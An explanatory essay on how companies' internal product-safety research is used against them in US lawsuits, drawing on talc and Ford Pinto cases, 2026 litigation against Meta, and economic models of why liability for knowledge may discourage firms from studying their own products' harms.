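# Internal safety research as evidence in lawsuits, and the incentive not to look

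## How a company's own study becomes evidence against it

In the United States, a company may have to pay for harm that its product causes, and what the company knew about the danger often determines whether it pays and how much. Internal research, meaning the studies a company runs or pays for on the effects of its own product, can lead the company to fix a danger before more people get hurt. If the company leaves the danger in place, a plaintiff (a person who sues) can use the same research to prove that the company knew. People disagree about whether this prospect discourages companies from running such studies, and much of the disagreement is about how a study gets into court and what a plaintiff can prove with it there.

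### From a slide to the jury

In a hypothetical case, a company makes a calorie-counting app that rewards users for every unbroken day of logging. A staff researcher surveys 4,000 users and finds that 9 percent of those under 20 skip meals to protect their streak. She puts the figure on a slide headed "Streaks may be pushing teens to under-eat" and sends it to her manager, who forwards it to the vice president in charge of the product. The vice president keeps the streaks because removing them in a test cut daily use by 4 percent. Two years later, the parents of a 17-year-old with an eating disorder sue the company.

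Their lawyers have never heard of the slide, but they get it through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. A request for all documents about streaks and eating covers the slide, the survey data, the drafts, the chat in which colleagues argued over the heading, and the email about the 4 percent. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve anything relevant to the dispute. If it deliberately destroys such material, a judge may tell jurors they can assume the material would have hurt the company. Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not ordinary product research, even if someone copied a lawyer on the email.

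Next the lawyers take the researcher's deposition, a recorded session of questions under oath before trial. They ask why she chose that heading, who received the slide and what she recommended. They can also make the company testify through a representative, who must answer questions about what the company as a whole knew. Such a witness can concede a great deal, as in the California Court of Appeal's *McNeal v. Whittaker, Clark & Daniels, Inc.* (2022), a case about asbestos in Old Spice talcum powder. The talc supplier's representative had played no part in the events of the 1970s, but he testified that by October 1973 the company "possessed testing which showed asbestos in talc", and that one named executive would "certainly" have known of any positive result. Former employees can be even more damaging. In the same court's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), about the fuel tank of the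 Ford Pinto, the main witness on what management knew was Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests.

Up to this point the public may have seen nothing, because companies usually hand over documents under a protective order that limits who may read them. That protection weakens once a lawyer attaches the slide to a court filing. The public has a presumptive right to read court files, so the company must give the judge a good reason to keep the slide sealed, and newspapers can ask the judge to unseal it. Once the slide is public, lawyers for every other family can read it too. The judges in Grimshaw quoted the law professor David Owen's observation that later plaintiffs often ride to verdicts and settlements "on the coattails of the firstcomers".

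The company can make a last attempt to keep the slide from the jury under the law of evidence. The hearsay rule bars many out-of-court statements when a party offers them to prove that what they assert is true. But under the federal rules, an employee's statement about her own work is not hearsay when an opponent offers it against her employer. California's rule is narrower and depends on whether she had authority to speak for the company on the subject. The parents can also offer the slide only to show that the vice president had been warned, and for that purpose the 9 percent need not be right. Outsiders' papers can be harder to get admitted. In McNeal, the supplier's own test results stayed in the case, but the Court of Appeal ruled out a 1976 memo in which a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official criticised the supplier's testing, because the memo recorded his opinions and he did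 not testify.

### What the plaintiff has to prove

The parents' most basic claim is that the company negligently failed to warn them. California's official jury instruction for this claim, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025), has seven elements, two of which concern the company's knowledge. The plaintiff must prove that the company "knew or reasonably should have known" both that the product was dangerous or likely to be dangerous in foreseeable use and that users would not realise the danger. The plaintiff must also prove, among other things, that a reasonable maker would have warned of the danger and that the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm.

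The law treats a firm as knowing what it "should have known", meaning what it would have learned by taking reasonable care. This is called constructive knowledge. The parents could therefore win without the slide, by showing that published research or users' complaints would have alerted a careful app-maker. The law also imposes a duty to test, meaning to make reasonable inquiries into a product's dangers. With the slide, the parents can skip most of the argument about what a careful company would have discovered, because the slide records what this company found.

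California also allows a failure-to-warn claim in strict liability, where the plaintiff need not show that the maker behaved unreasonably. Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), the risk must still have been known, or knowable from generally accepted science, when the company sold the product. The council's notes cite a state Supreme Court ruling that courts treat a maker as knowing what an expert in its field would know, regardless of what it actually knew. A private study therefore adds little where published science has already established the danger. It matters far more where little has been published, as is usually the case for a new product. The plaintiff then struggles to show what a careful firm should have known but, in negligence at least, can rely on what this firm did know.

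A second kind of claim concerns deception. A state attorney general, or customers themselves, can sue under a consumer-protection statute and compare the company's public statements with its private findings. Suppose the app's website promised that streaks build healthy habits while the slide was in the vice president's inbox. Many statutes cover a statement likely to mislead people whether or not the company knew it was misleading, some require knowledge, and wilful violations often bring higher penalties. Even where the plaintiff need not prove knowledge, a contrary internal finding is strong evidence that the public statement was misleading. Such comparisons figured in the 2026 verdicts against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

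Such comparisons depend on exact wording, and judges can disagree about them, as they did in McNeal, a dispute over punitive damages. In 1976 an executive of the talc supplier wrote, in a letter that went to the FDA, that none of about 74 ore samples analysed over four years had shown detectable asbestos. He left out three reports from 1972 and 1973 that had found some. Two of the three Court of Appeal judges saw no deliberate concealment, because the letter did not claim that the company had never found asbestos and the FDA had long known of positive results for talc products. Justice Wiley, dissenting, thought the jury was entitled to call the letter fraudulent.

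Punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish and deter especially blameworthy conduct, demand much more. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3294*, the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing evidence", which means showing that the fact is highly probable and not merely more likely than not. The statute defines the three terms as follows:

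- Malice is conduct intended to injure the plaintiff, or "despicable conduct" carried on with a wilful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others.
- Oppression is despicable conduct that inflicts cruel and unjust hardship on someone whose rights the defendant consciously disregards.
- Fraud is deliberately misstating or hiding an important fact that the defendant knows, in order to take away someone's property or legal rights or to injure them in some other way.

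To win punitive damages from a corporation, the plaintiff must also connect the wrong to an officer, director or managing agent. The Judicial Council's *CACI No. 3945. Punitive Damages* (2025) lets jurors find that connection if such a person committed the wrongful conduct, authorised it, or learned of it afterwards and approved it. A managing agent is an employee with enough independent authority that his or her decisions "ultimately determine corporate policy". The researcher in the invented case almost certainly does not qualify, so her knowledge alone would not support a punitive award. The vice president probably does, which makes the email that forwarded the slide about as useful to the parents on this point as the slide itself.

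| Claim | Knowledge the plaintiff must prove | What an internal study adds |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn (negligence or strict liability) | Actual or constructive | Direct proof of actual knowledge, most useful where published science is thin |
| Consumer deception | Often neither; some statutes require knowledge | A private finding to set against the public statement |
| Punitive damages in California | Actual, on the part of an officer, director or managing agent, or approval by one | Proof that a decision-maker had notice of probable harm and went ahead |

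### Why conscious disregard is hard to show without documents

The modern test for conscious disregard comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979). The defendant must have been "aware of the probable dangerous consequences of his conduct" and must have deliberately failed to avoid them. *Taylor* concerned a drunk driver, whose awareness is easy to infer because the dangers of drunk driving are common knowledge. Few product dangers are as widely known, so jurors have to decide, sometimes decades later, what particular executives believed at a particular time about the likelihood of an injury. Executives rarely volunteer that they expected people to get hurt. In *McNeal*, only one of the supplier's executives from the 1970s testified, by deposition.

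Courts accept indirect proof, and a dated document with a list of recipients is about the best kind there is. In Grimshaw, for example, a 1972 Pinto stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car struck it from behind. The driver died, and 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw suffered disfiguring burns. Ford's own crash tests had shown the fuel tank tearing open at 21 miles per hour, while some modified cars had passed. Changes costing $15.30 a car would have kept the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

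To win punitive damages, the plaintiffs had to show that the test results had reached the people who approved the car, not just the test engineers. Copp testified that senior management had gone ahead knowing of the danger, and his successor admitted that the results had gone up the chain of command. The plaintiffs also had a company report, discussed in April 1971 at a meeting chaired by a vice president, on the money Ford would save by deferring fixes. The Court of Appeal called much of this evidence "necessarily circumstantial" but found it sufficient. It upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge had reduced from the jury's $125 million. The standard of proof was lower then, because the court refused to require clear and convincing evidence, which section 3294 now requires.

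Recent talc cases show that a claim can fail even when the plaintiff has plenty of documents. The McNeal jury awarded $3 million in punitive damages, but the Court of Appeal reversed. The supplier's executives knew in the early 1970s that some samples contained asbestos. But the plaintiff had stopped using the powder in 1980, and doctors did not connect talcum powder with mesothelioma, the cancer he developed, until 1994. No evidence showed that the executives knew trace amounts would probably injure anyone. The majority wrote that "malice is a far cry from negligence" and contrasted the supplier with Union Carbide, which had decided internally that it would be prudent to assume its asbestos could cause mesothelioma, while hinting to customers that its brand might be different.

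*Echeverria v. Johnson & Johnson* (2019) came out the same way. The evidence supported a finding that the company should have warned about talc and ovarian cancer, but not a finding of malice, partly because scientists had access to everything the company knew about the risk. In March 2026, Los Angeles judge Ruth Ann Kwan struck $950 million in punitive damages from another verdict against the company (Daily Journal, *Judge vacates $950M in punitive damages in Johnson & Johnson talc verdict*, 2026). According to AM 1380 The Answer's *L.A. judge tosses $950M verdict in J&J talc trial*, she held that the plaintiffs also had to prove the company knew its powder contained enough asbestos to "cause a high probability of injury". She did not change the $16 million in compensation.

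The plaintiffs in these cases lacked evidence that the companies privately knew their products would probably harm users. Section 3294 makes that knowledge decisive, and a survey of a product's effects on its users comes much closer to proving it than a test for asbestos in a batch of talc, which shows only what the product contains. If the company never publishes the survey, it can't defend itself by saying that outside scientists knew just as much. One survey may still be too weak to show that harm was probable. The app-maker could argue that 9 percent of respondents skipping meals falls far short of a high probability of an eating disorder, and a judge might agree.

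A company is most exposed legally when it learns of a serious danger and carries on. Conscious disregard requires a deliberate failure to avoid the danger, so an app-maker that dropped the streaks or warned parents promptly would have a good defense against the claim for punitive damages. The slide could still help earlier users argue that streaks had caused their injuries.

Punitive damages can be large. The Judicial Council quotes the US Supreme Court's 2003 guidance that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution, and that awards above four times may be close to the constitutional limit. The ratio was about 1.4 to 1 in Grimshaw and, before the reversal, nearly 7 to 1 in McNeal. If the parents in the invented case won $2 million in compensation and four times as much in punitive damages, $8 million of their $10 million would depend on proof of what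 the vice president knew. The jury could not punish the company directly for harm to other teenagers, but it could consider that harm in judging how reprehensible the conduct was. Those teenagers' families could then use the same slide in their own trials.

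## What the cases against Meta decided in 2026

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided a real case much like the invented one. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian identified in court papers as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She blamed the two apps for compulsive use that worsened her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia (a distressing fixation on supposed flaws in one's looks). She also sued TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, but both settled before the trial. Thousands of other young people have brought similar claims, and hers was the first bellwether trial, a test case used to gauge how juries may value the rest.

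Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Her lawyers therefore based their case on design features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. The companies' internal documents became central because the jury was judging decisions that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had made.

### The Los Angeles verdict

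The jurors first decided that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and that its negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. Neither question, as worded in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, required them to decide what the company knew. Meta and Google mostly contested causation, arguing that abuse and conflict at home explained her troubles and that her therapists had given social media little attention. But she only had to show that the apps were one substantial cause among others. Ten of the twelve jurors thought she had, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), and California requires nine.

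The failure-to-warn claim involved five more questions, which closely follow the state's standard instruction. The jury answered yes to the most important one, whether Meta knew or should "reasonably have known" that Instagram was likely to be dangerous when minors used it in foreseeable ways. The law did not require jurors to decide which, so some may have believed that Meta knew and others only that it should have known. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reported a finding that the companies "were aware" of possible harm to minors, which is more than this answer establishes.

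Jurors had to consider actual knowledge only on a second *Verdict Form*, which dealt with damages. There they found that K.G.M. had proved by clear and convincing evidence that Meta acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", and they found the same for YouTube. Because the form combined all three in one question, outsiders can't tell which of them the jurors had in mind.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. The two sides then argued over punitive damages. The judge told jurors that Meta's shareholder equity was about $217 billion. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that K.G.M.'s lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed them a jar of M&Ms, each representing $1 billion of the two companies' value, and told them to talk to Meta "in Meta money". After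 about 40 minutes, the jury awarded $3 million in punitive damages, split in the same proportions, so Meta owed $4.2 million in total.

Meta's share of the punitive damages, $2.1 million, is very little for the company. Meta reported $201 billion in revenue for 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which is about $2.1 million every five and a half minutes. The punitive damages only equaled the compensation, though the Constitution might have allowed several times as much. A juror who gave her name as Victoria told reporters that "we wanted them to feel it", but the jury seems to have considered what K.G.M. might earn rather than what Meta could afford. Victoria said they had based the compensation on an average salary over 40 years, AFP reported.

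Lanier told Casady (2026), in *Lanier Talks Jury Selection, Outcome, What's Next After Win Against Meta, Google*, that he had chosen jurors he thought likely to find liability, even if that meant a smaller award, and had warned his team that they might win only $250,000. Another jury could easily award more. No other jury has awarded punitive damages against a social media company over harm to young users, so this one figure is a poor guide to how much a company will have to pay when plaintiffs prove what it knew.

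### Judge Kuhl's ruling and the appeals

Meta and Google asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and on June 9 she refused both. Her refusal to order a new trial is the stronger endorsement of the verdict, because a California judge deciding that request may weigh the evidence afresh, while a judge asked to throw out a verdict considers only whether the evidence could support it.

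Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from a firm that represents K.G.M., quotes the judge's main conclusions. She held that Meta had "never provided adequate warnings" about the harm its design features did to minors. She saw substantial evidence for punitive damages in Meta's "willful and conscious disregard for the rights and safety of its minor users", wording close to the statute's definition of malice. So in her view, the jury could reasonably infer that Meta knew of the danger. She also cited evidence that Google's YouTube "prioritized its own profits over the safety concerns of its minor users".

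Kuhl also rejected the Section 230 defense. She wrote that the law does not address the companies' design choices and that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. CNA reported her reasoning and a Meta spokesperson's reply that the company expected to win on appeal. Meta filed its notice of appeal on July 7, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube had also appealed by July 15. Both appeals were still pending in early December 2026.

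A critical commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, predicts that Section 230 will be a key issue. If the Court of Appeal decides that the law bars these claims, the verdict will be overturned, however damning the documents are. Meta could challenge the punitive award separately by citing the talc cases, where the courts wanted proof that executives knew injury was probable. It could argue that even executives who knew some teenagers felt worse after scrolling, or struggled to stop, did not know that Instagram would probably make them ill.

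### Why New Mexico sued over deception

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million in civil penalties for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. The jury deliberated for less than a day. The state had sued in December 2023 after an undercover investigation of child sex trafficking on Facebook and Instagram.

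The state's lawyers also had Section 230 in mind. The New Mexico Department of Justice explains in a briefing that the complaint targeted Meta's own conduct and deliberately avoided suing the company as a publisher. Meta's public assurances about safety are its own speech, so a claim that they were misleading does not require holding Meta responsible for other people's posts.

Deception claims also let the state avoid the hardest part of K.G.M.'s case, which was connecting Instagram to her own illness when the defense could point to her childhood as another explanation. New Mexico did not have to prove that any particular person believed Meta's statements or was harmed. Its Unfair Practices Act covers misleading statements that a seller makes knowingly, and the state's courts treat a statement as knowing if reasonable diligence would have revealed the truth. Penalties under the act require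 a wilful violation.

An internal finding can therefore help prove both the deception and the company's state of mind, and it doesn't have to be strong science. If an executive calls a product safe while holding a survey that suggests otherwise, jurors may decide that he left out something important, even if the survey later turns out to be wrong. The survey would be much less useful to the state if the company had already published it.

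Internal research was only part of New Mexico's evidence, though. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes testimony from police and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which called many of Meta's reports of abuse "junk". The jury also heard that Meta had made encrypted chats the default despite internal warnings that this would make it harder to investigate predators. An engineer or a safety team can give such warnings without anyone running a study.

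Penalties can grow very large because they are set per violation. The jury found 75,000 violations and applied the maximum of $5,000 to each, according to PPC Land. In a second New Mexico case, about privacy and content moderation on Facebook, another Santa Fe jury found in September that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders were misleading. It counted more than 43 million violations, based on how many people each statement had reached.

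By far the largest judgment against Meta in 2026, a $25 billion penalty in New Mexico, had little to do with research on what its products do to users. The case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm harvested Facebook users' data. The state's lawyers cited, among other statements, Mark Zuckerberg's 2010 promise in a newspaper article that Facebook would never sell users' information. Judge Francis Mathew said state law warranted more than $219 billion before he reduced the penalty, according to Mint's *Meta Platforms ordered to pay $25 billion in New Mexico*. The final amount is less than $600 per violation. Meta had argued for no more than about $3.4 billion and says it will appeal.

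In the second phase of the child-safety case, which Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard without a jury, the state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's health or safety. He agreed on August 6, calling Meta's platforms "a significant contributing cause" of a teen mental health crisis in the state (quoted in Tech Policy Press). He ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards repairing the damage, of which $420 million will go to treatment for young people (Ortutay and Yu, 2026). The sum depends mainly on the extent of the harm and the cost of treating it. Internal studies can help to prove these too, but so can public health data. Meta has said it will appeal.

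### The settlements

The largest group of state claims went to trial in Oakland, California, on August 18. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first among 29 states that accused Meta of breaking their consumer-protection laws and a federal law on children's data. An advisory jury sat with the judge, who would make the final decision. On the eve of the trial, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) listed among the states' central allegations that Meta had designed its apps to hook minors despite what its own researchers had told it.

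No jury ruled on that claim, because the trial ended before its fifth day. On August 26 the judge approved the multistate settlement. According to the law firm Hunton, Meta is expected to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, and the total could reach $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met, chiefly that rival platforms make comparable deals. Texas made a separate agreement worth about $1 billion, which is why news reports often give a total of $18 billion. Florida and New Mexico did not join the multistate settlement.

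Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to default time limits for teenagers and an outside auditor. It also agreed to an order against further misleading statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's office (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The base payment comes to about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue.

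The first school district due for trial, a small one in rural eastern Kentucky, also settled with all the companies before its June date, for a total of $27 million, The Standard reported from public records. More than 1,000 districts have sued, and courts have picked Charleston, South Carolina, and Tucson, Arizona, to go next. Some districts will not reach trial, because proof that a company knew of a danger does not help a plaintiff whom the law does not allow to sue. *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* (Curley, 2026) reported that a California appeals court refused in November to revive four districts' negligence and nuisance claims.

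Individual cases have kept ending before a jury could hear them. The plaintiff in the second planned Los Angeles trial, due in July, settled with TikTok, Snap and YouTube and dropped his claims against Meta. In August another teenager settled with TikTok and dropped her case against the other defendants. That left two young women, S.J. and K.D.B., whose joint trial began with jury selection on October 28. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both. Meta settled with S.J. a few days before jury selection and with K.D.B. on October 30, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*.

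Snap, the only remaining defendant, announced settlements with both plaintiffs on November 2, during jury selection (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). The trial ended before jurors could consider what Snap knew.

The terms are confidential, but Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Meta paid two teenagers a combined $7 million in this period, according to Morris in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. That averages $3.5 million each, not far below the $4.2 million the K.G.M. jury had ordered Meta to pay. Morris counts about 9,800 pending cases against the four companies, roughly 2,000 of them from school districts. If Meta paid $3.5 million in each of the other 7,800, the total would be about $27 billion. The true figure is likely much lower, because companies pay more to avoid an imminent trial and many of the remaining claims are probably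 weaker. But the calculation helps explain why Meta would pay millions to avoid another jury trial.

### How much of this came from research

The table separates the sums by the knowledge each claim required.

| Outcome | Sum | What Meta had to know | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M., compensation | $3 million ($2.1 million from Meta) | At most, what a careful firm should have known | On appeal |
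| K.G.M., punitive damages | $3 million ($2.1 million from Meta) | The danger itself | On appeal |
| New Mexico, child-safety penalties | $375 million | That its statements were misleading, or that diligence would have shown it | Meta plans to appeal |
| New Mexico, abatement | $567 million | Less important than the harm to the public | Meta plans to appeal |
| New Mexico, privacy penalties | $25 billion | As for the child-safety penalties | Meta plans to appeal |
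| Multistate settlement | $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion | Nothing decided | Approved, with no admission |

Only the punitive damages in K.G.M.'s case strictly required proof that Meta knew of the danger to users, and internal studies were one of several sources of that proof. *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube*, published by her lawyers at The Lanier Law Firm, lists their key evidence. Only one item is internal research, a study of 1,000 teenagers that Meta had sponsored. The others are a 2015 estimate that more than 4 million children under 13 were on Instagram, a message in which an employee called the app "like a drug", testimony from Zuckerberg and from Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, and a psychiatrist's expert opinion. Jurors also saw a strategy memo that read: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens."

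A company could stop studying its users' wellbeing and still produce most of these documents, because it would still need to count its users and plan for growth, and its employees would still write to each other. In November, WUWM's *Project Gryffindor* (2026) reported on Meta presentations from 2023 and 2024 that lawyers had obtained through discovery in the federal cases. The presentations describe a programme for schools, which Meta has promoted as a safety measure, as a way to increase "acquisition" of teenage users. Plaintiffs can use these business plans much as they would use a study, by comparing the purpose Meta gave privately with the one it gave publicly.

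Jurors' comments after the Los Angeles verdict also suggest that research was not the deciding factor. K.G.M.'s lawyers thought that evidence of what the companies knew had swayed the jury, but the two jurors who spoke to reporters talked about other things. One of them, Victoria, said the panel had looked hard at what protections the platforms had in place. She also said Zuckerberg had changed parts of his testimony "back and forth, and that didn't sit well with us". These were brief remarks by two of the twelve jurors, and internal documents may have mattered indirectly, since Lanier had used them to challenge Zuckerberg on the stand. Still, an executive who testifies poorly can hurt a company whatever its researchers have found.

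The verdict against YouTube is perhaps better evidence. The lawyers' published list includes no YouTube study of harm to users. When arguing over punitive damages, Lanier returned to YouTube's growth target, a "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. The jury still found that YouTube, like Meta, had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and it set each company's punitive damages equal to that company's share of the compensation. Meta's internal research may have contributed to its 70 percent share of the blame, but it did not lead the jury to set punitive damages at a higher rate for Meta than for YouTube.

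## The view that liability for knowledge teaches firms not to look

A company lawyer who followed the K.G.M. trial might conclude that Meta would have been better off without its study of 1,000 teenagers, which K.G.M.'s lawyers used to help prove what Meta knew. A firm that knows nothing avoids knowledge-based liability, which is liability that arises from, or grows with, what a firm actually knew. A company can therefore protect itself by fixing the dangers it finds or by not looking for any. The second approach is strategic ignorance, which means choosing not to find something out because knowing it would be damaging, in this case in court.

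Economists who study the law have made the most careful versions of this argument. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, warned that duties to disclose risks could be "largely self-defeating" if they discouraged research, because firms would then have little to disclose. The law professor Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, went further, writing that more liability "spoils the incentives of manufacturers to invest actively in safety research".

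Others have noticed that bad publicity creates the same temptation. The Wall Street Journal began publishing Facebook's leaked research in September 2021. Later that month, *Why these Facebook research scandals are different*, in the newsletter Platformer, called doing less research "one natural reaction" and imagined the reasoning as "no more negative studies, no more negative headlines!" The article argued for more research and routine publication. Mark Zuckerberg, however, raised the idea of changing Meta's approach to such research in a 2021 email. The economists worked out when a firm that cares only about money would stop looking, but none of this proves that lawsuits make firms stop.

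### When it pays a firm to learn about a risk

The starting point is *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992), which models a firm that is about to do something that may hurt people. The firm knows the odds that the activity is dangerous and can pay to find out whether it is. It then decides how much to spend on precautions. Shavell assumed that the firm is uninsured and risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 10 percent chance of losing $10 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million. Research is worth something to such a firm only if it arrives in time to change the precautions.

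Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was and whether or not it knew of the risk, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. It bears the same costs as society does for research, precautions and injuries. A study that would save society more than it costs would save the firm just as much, so the firm does the right amount of research and takes the right precautions.

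Under negligence, the firm pays only if its precautions fell short, and Shavell found that the result depends on what the court expects the firm to have known. Bajtelsmit and Thistle, in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, describe several versions of the negligence rule. In one, the court treats a failure to do the research as negligent in itself, which gives a risk-neutral firm good reason to do it. In another, the court asks only whether the firm was careful enough given what it actually knew, and the firm can be better off not knowing about the risk.

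Suppose a firm that has done no research can avoid liability by spending $8 million on precautions. It would need to spend only $1 million if it knew the product was fairly safe, but $30 million if it knew the product was dangerous. If the chance of danger is 30 percent, a firm that does the research should expect to spend $9.7 million (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 30), $1.7 million more than one that doesn't. The firm pays no damages either way, because it always meets the standard for what it knows, so it would refuse the research even if it were free. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that this happens whenever the ideal spending on precautions rises at an increasing rate as the potential harm grows.

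Real law mixes these rules. Constructive knowledge gives a firm some reason, in theory, to investigate, while California's test for punitive damages is much closer to the rule that rewards ignorance. Shavell's analysis therefore supports a fairly narrow version of the view, in which the pressure towards ignorance comes from the parts of the law that depend on actual knowledge. Negligence law can even have the opposite effect. In a second 1992 paper, cited by Bajtelsmit and Thistle, Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued that firms may do too much research under a negligence rule, since a firm that learns the right precautions and takes them escapes liability altogether.

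Insurance can make ignorance attractive even under strict liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle considered firms that dislike risk and can buy insurance at a fair price. A firm that investigates may discover that it is a bad risk and face higher costs from then on, while one that stays ignorant can insure at the average rate. A firm may therefore prefer not to investigate, if avoiding that gamble is worth more to it than choosing better precautions. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also describe an insurance policy that removes the problem by charging every firm the same premium and giving a rebate to those that investigate and then take the extra precautions a dangerous activity needs.

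### The value of being able to keep quiet

Polinsky and Shavell asked a different question, which is whether a firm does more research if it may keep bad results to itself. Their fullest answer is in the journal version of their paper, Polinsky and Shavell (2010), which appeared in print in 2012. Each firm in their model sells its own product and can pay to learn how much harm the product does. Customers know the odds but can't tell whether a firm that publishes nothing has done no research or is hiding a bad result. A firm with a good result can prove it. Where disclosure is compulsory, the state can find out what a firm knows, and the paper cites the state's power to compel testimony under oath.

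In the paper's first model, firms never pay for the harm, so customers bear it and will pay less for a product they think is risky. A firm earns profit π(h) when customers know that the expected harm is h. If the firm must publish, research is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]) to it, which is its average profit when customers know the true risk, minus its profit when they know only the average risk. If publishing is optional, the firm publishes only results that are better than what customers assume about silent firms, so it keeps the benefit of good news and avoids part of the loss from bad news.

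An example using some numbers from the paper's appendix shows the size of the effect. Nine in ten customers value a product at $5 and the rest at $7, and it costs nothing to make. There is an 80 percent chance that it does $4 of harm to each user and a 20 percent chance that it does $6. An untested product does $4.40 of harm on average, so if disclosure is compulsory, an untested firm can charge 60 cents and sell to everyone. If disclosure is optional and half of all firms do the research, the silent firms are a mixture of untested ones and ones hiding a $6 result. Their products do $4.67 of harm on average, so these firms can charge only 33 cents.

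| Profit per potential customer | Disclosure compulsory | Disclosure optional |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, harm is $4 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Tested, harm is $6 | $0.10 | $0.33 |
| Not tested | $0.60 | $0.33 |
| Value of testing, before its cost | $0.22 | $0.53 |

The right to keep quiet more than doubles what research is worth to the firm. Only about 5 cents of the increase comes from hiding bad results. The other 27 cents come from customers' suspicion of silent firms, which costs a firm money when it has no good result to show. If customers never thought about the silence, testing would be worth 32 cents, still more than under compulsory disclosure, but by much less. Few teenagers wonder what an app's maker hasn't published, so the 32-cent figure is probably the better guide to social media.

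Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either compulsory or optional disclosure could be better for society, and they found no simple rule for telling which. Making disclosure optional leads firms to do more research, but society then makes less use of what they find. Firms tend to do too little research because customers get part of the benefit. When demand is linear, a firm that must publish captures exactly half of the information's value to society. The advantage of optional disclosure in their model is that more good news reaches customers, although firms still hide the bad news.

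The analysis then considers firms that are liable for harm. Under negligence, a firm takes the precautions the law requires and so never pays damages. Customers still bear the harm, and all the earlier results hold. Under strict liability, customers expect full compensation, so they ignore the risk when deciding what to buy, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory. The firm still wants to know the risk so that it can set a price that covers future damages. If users can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug only with meals, the firm even has a reason to publish unfavorable findings, since it pays for the injuries they fail to avoid.

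This paper omits several things that matter when it is cited against product lawsuits. It covers negligence in making the product but not failure to warn, and it has no punitive damages. In its model, the firm also chooses its precautions before it learns the risk, so research never leads to a safer product. The paper applies less directly to internal research, through discovery, which works like a partial disclosure rule. A company that expects its slides to come out in court can no longer count on hiding a bad result, and by the paper's logic, that makes research worth less to the company.

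### A study the firm is better off without

A simple calculation shows the effect of a penalty for knowing. Suppose the maker of the invented calorie-counting app is deciding whether to pay for its survey. The figures are illustrative and in millions of dollars.

- The survey costs 2 and brings in 4, because it also shows the company what its users like.
- The chance that streaks do hidden harm is 0.3.
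- If they do, the company expects to pay 100 in damages and settlements.
- A fix would cost 60, mostly in lost use, and would cut that payment by 50.
- If the company knows of the harm and does not fix it, it pays another 80.

The first case leaves out the last item. If the survey reveals harm, the company can leave the streaks alone and pay 100, or fix them and pay 110 (60 for the fix and the remaining 50 in damages), so it leaves them alone. It would have paid the same 100 if it had never looked, so the discovery costs it nothing. The survey is worth 4 − 2 = +2, so the company runs it and ignores any harm it finds.

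With the penalty of 80, leaving the streaks alone after a bad result would cost 180, so the company would fix them for 110. But the company knows before it orders the survey that it will pay only 100 if it never looks. Finding the harm would therefore cost it an extra 10, and the survey has a 0.3 chance of finding it. The survey is now worth 4 − 2 + 0.3 × (100 − 110) = −1, so the company cancels it.

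| If the streaks are harmful, the company pays | No penalty for knowing | Penalty of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| It never looked | 100 | 100 |
| It knows and leaves them | 100 | 180 |
| It knows and fixes them | 110 | 110 |
| **Value of the survey to the company** | **+2** | **−1** |

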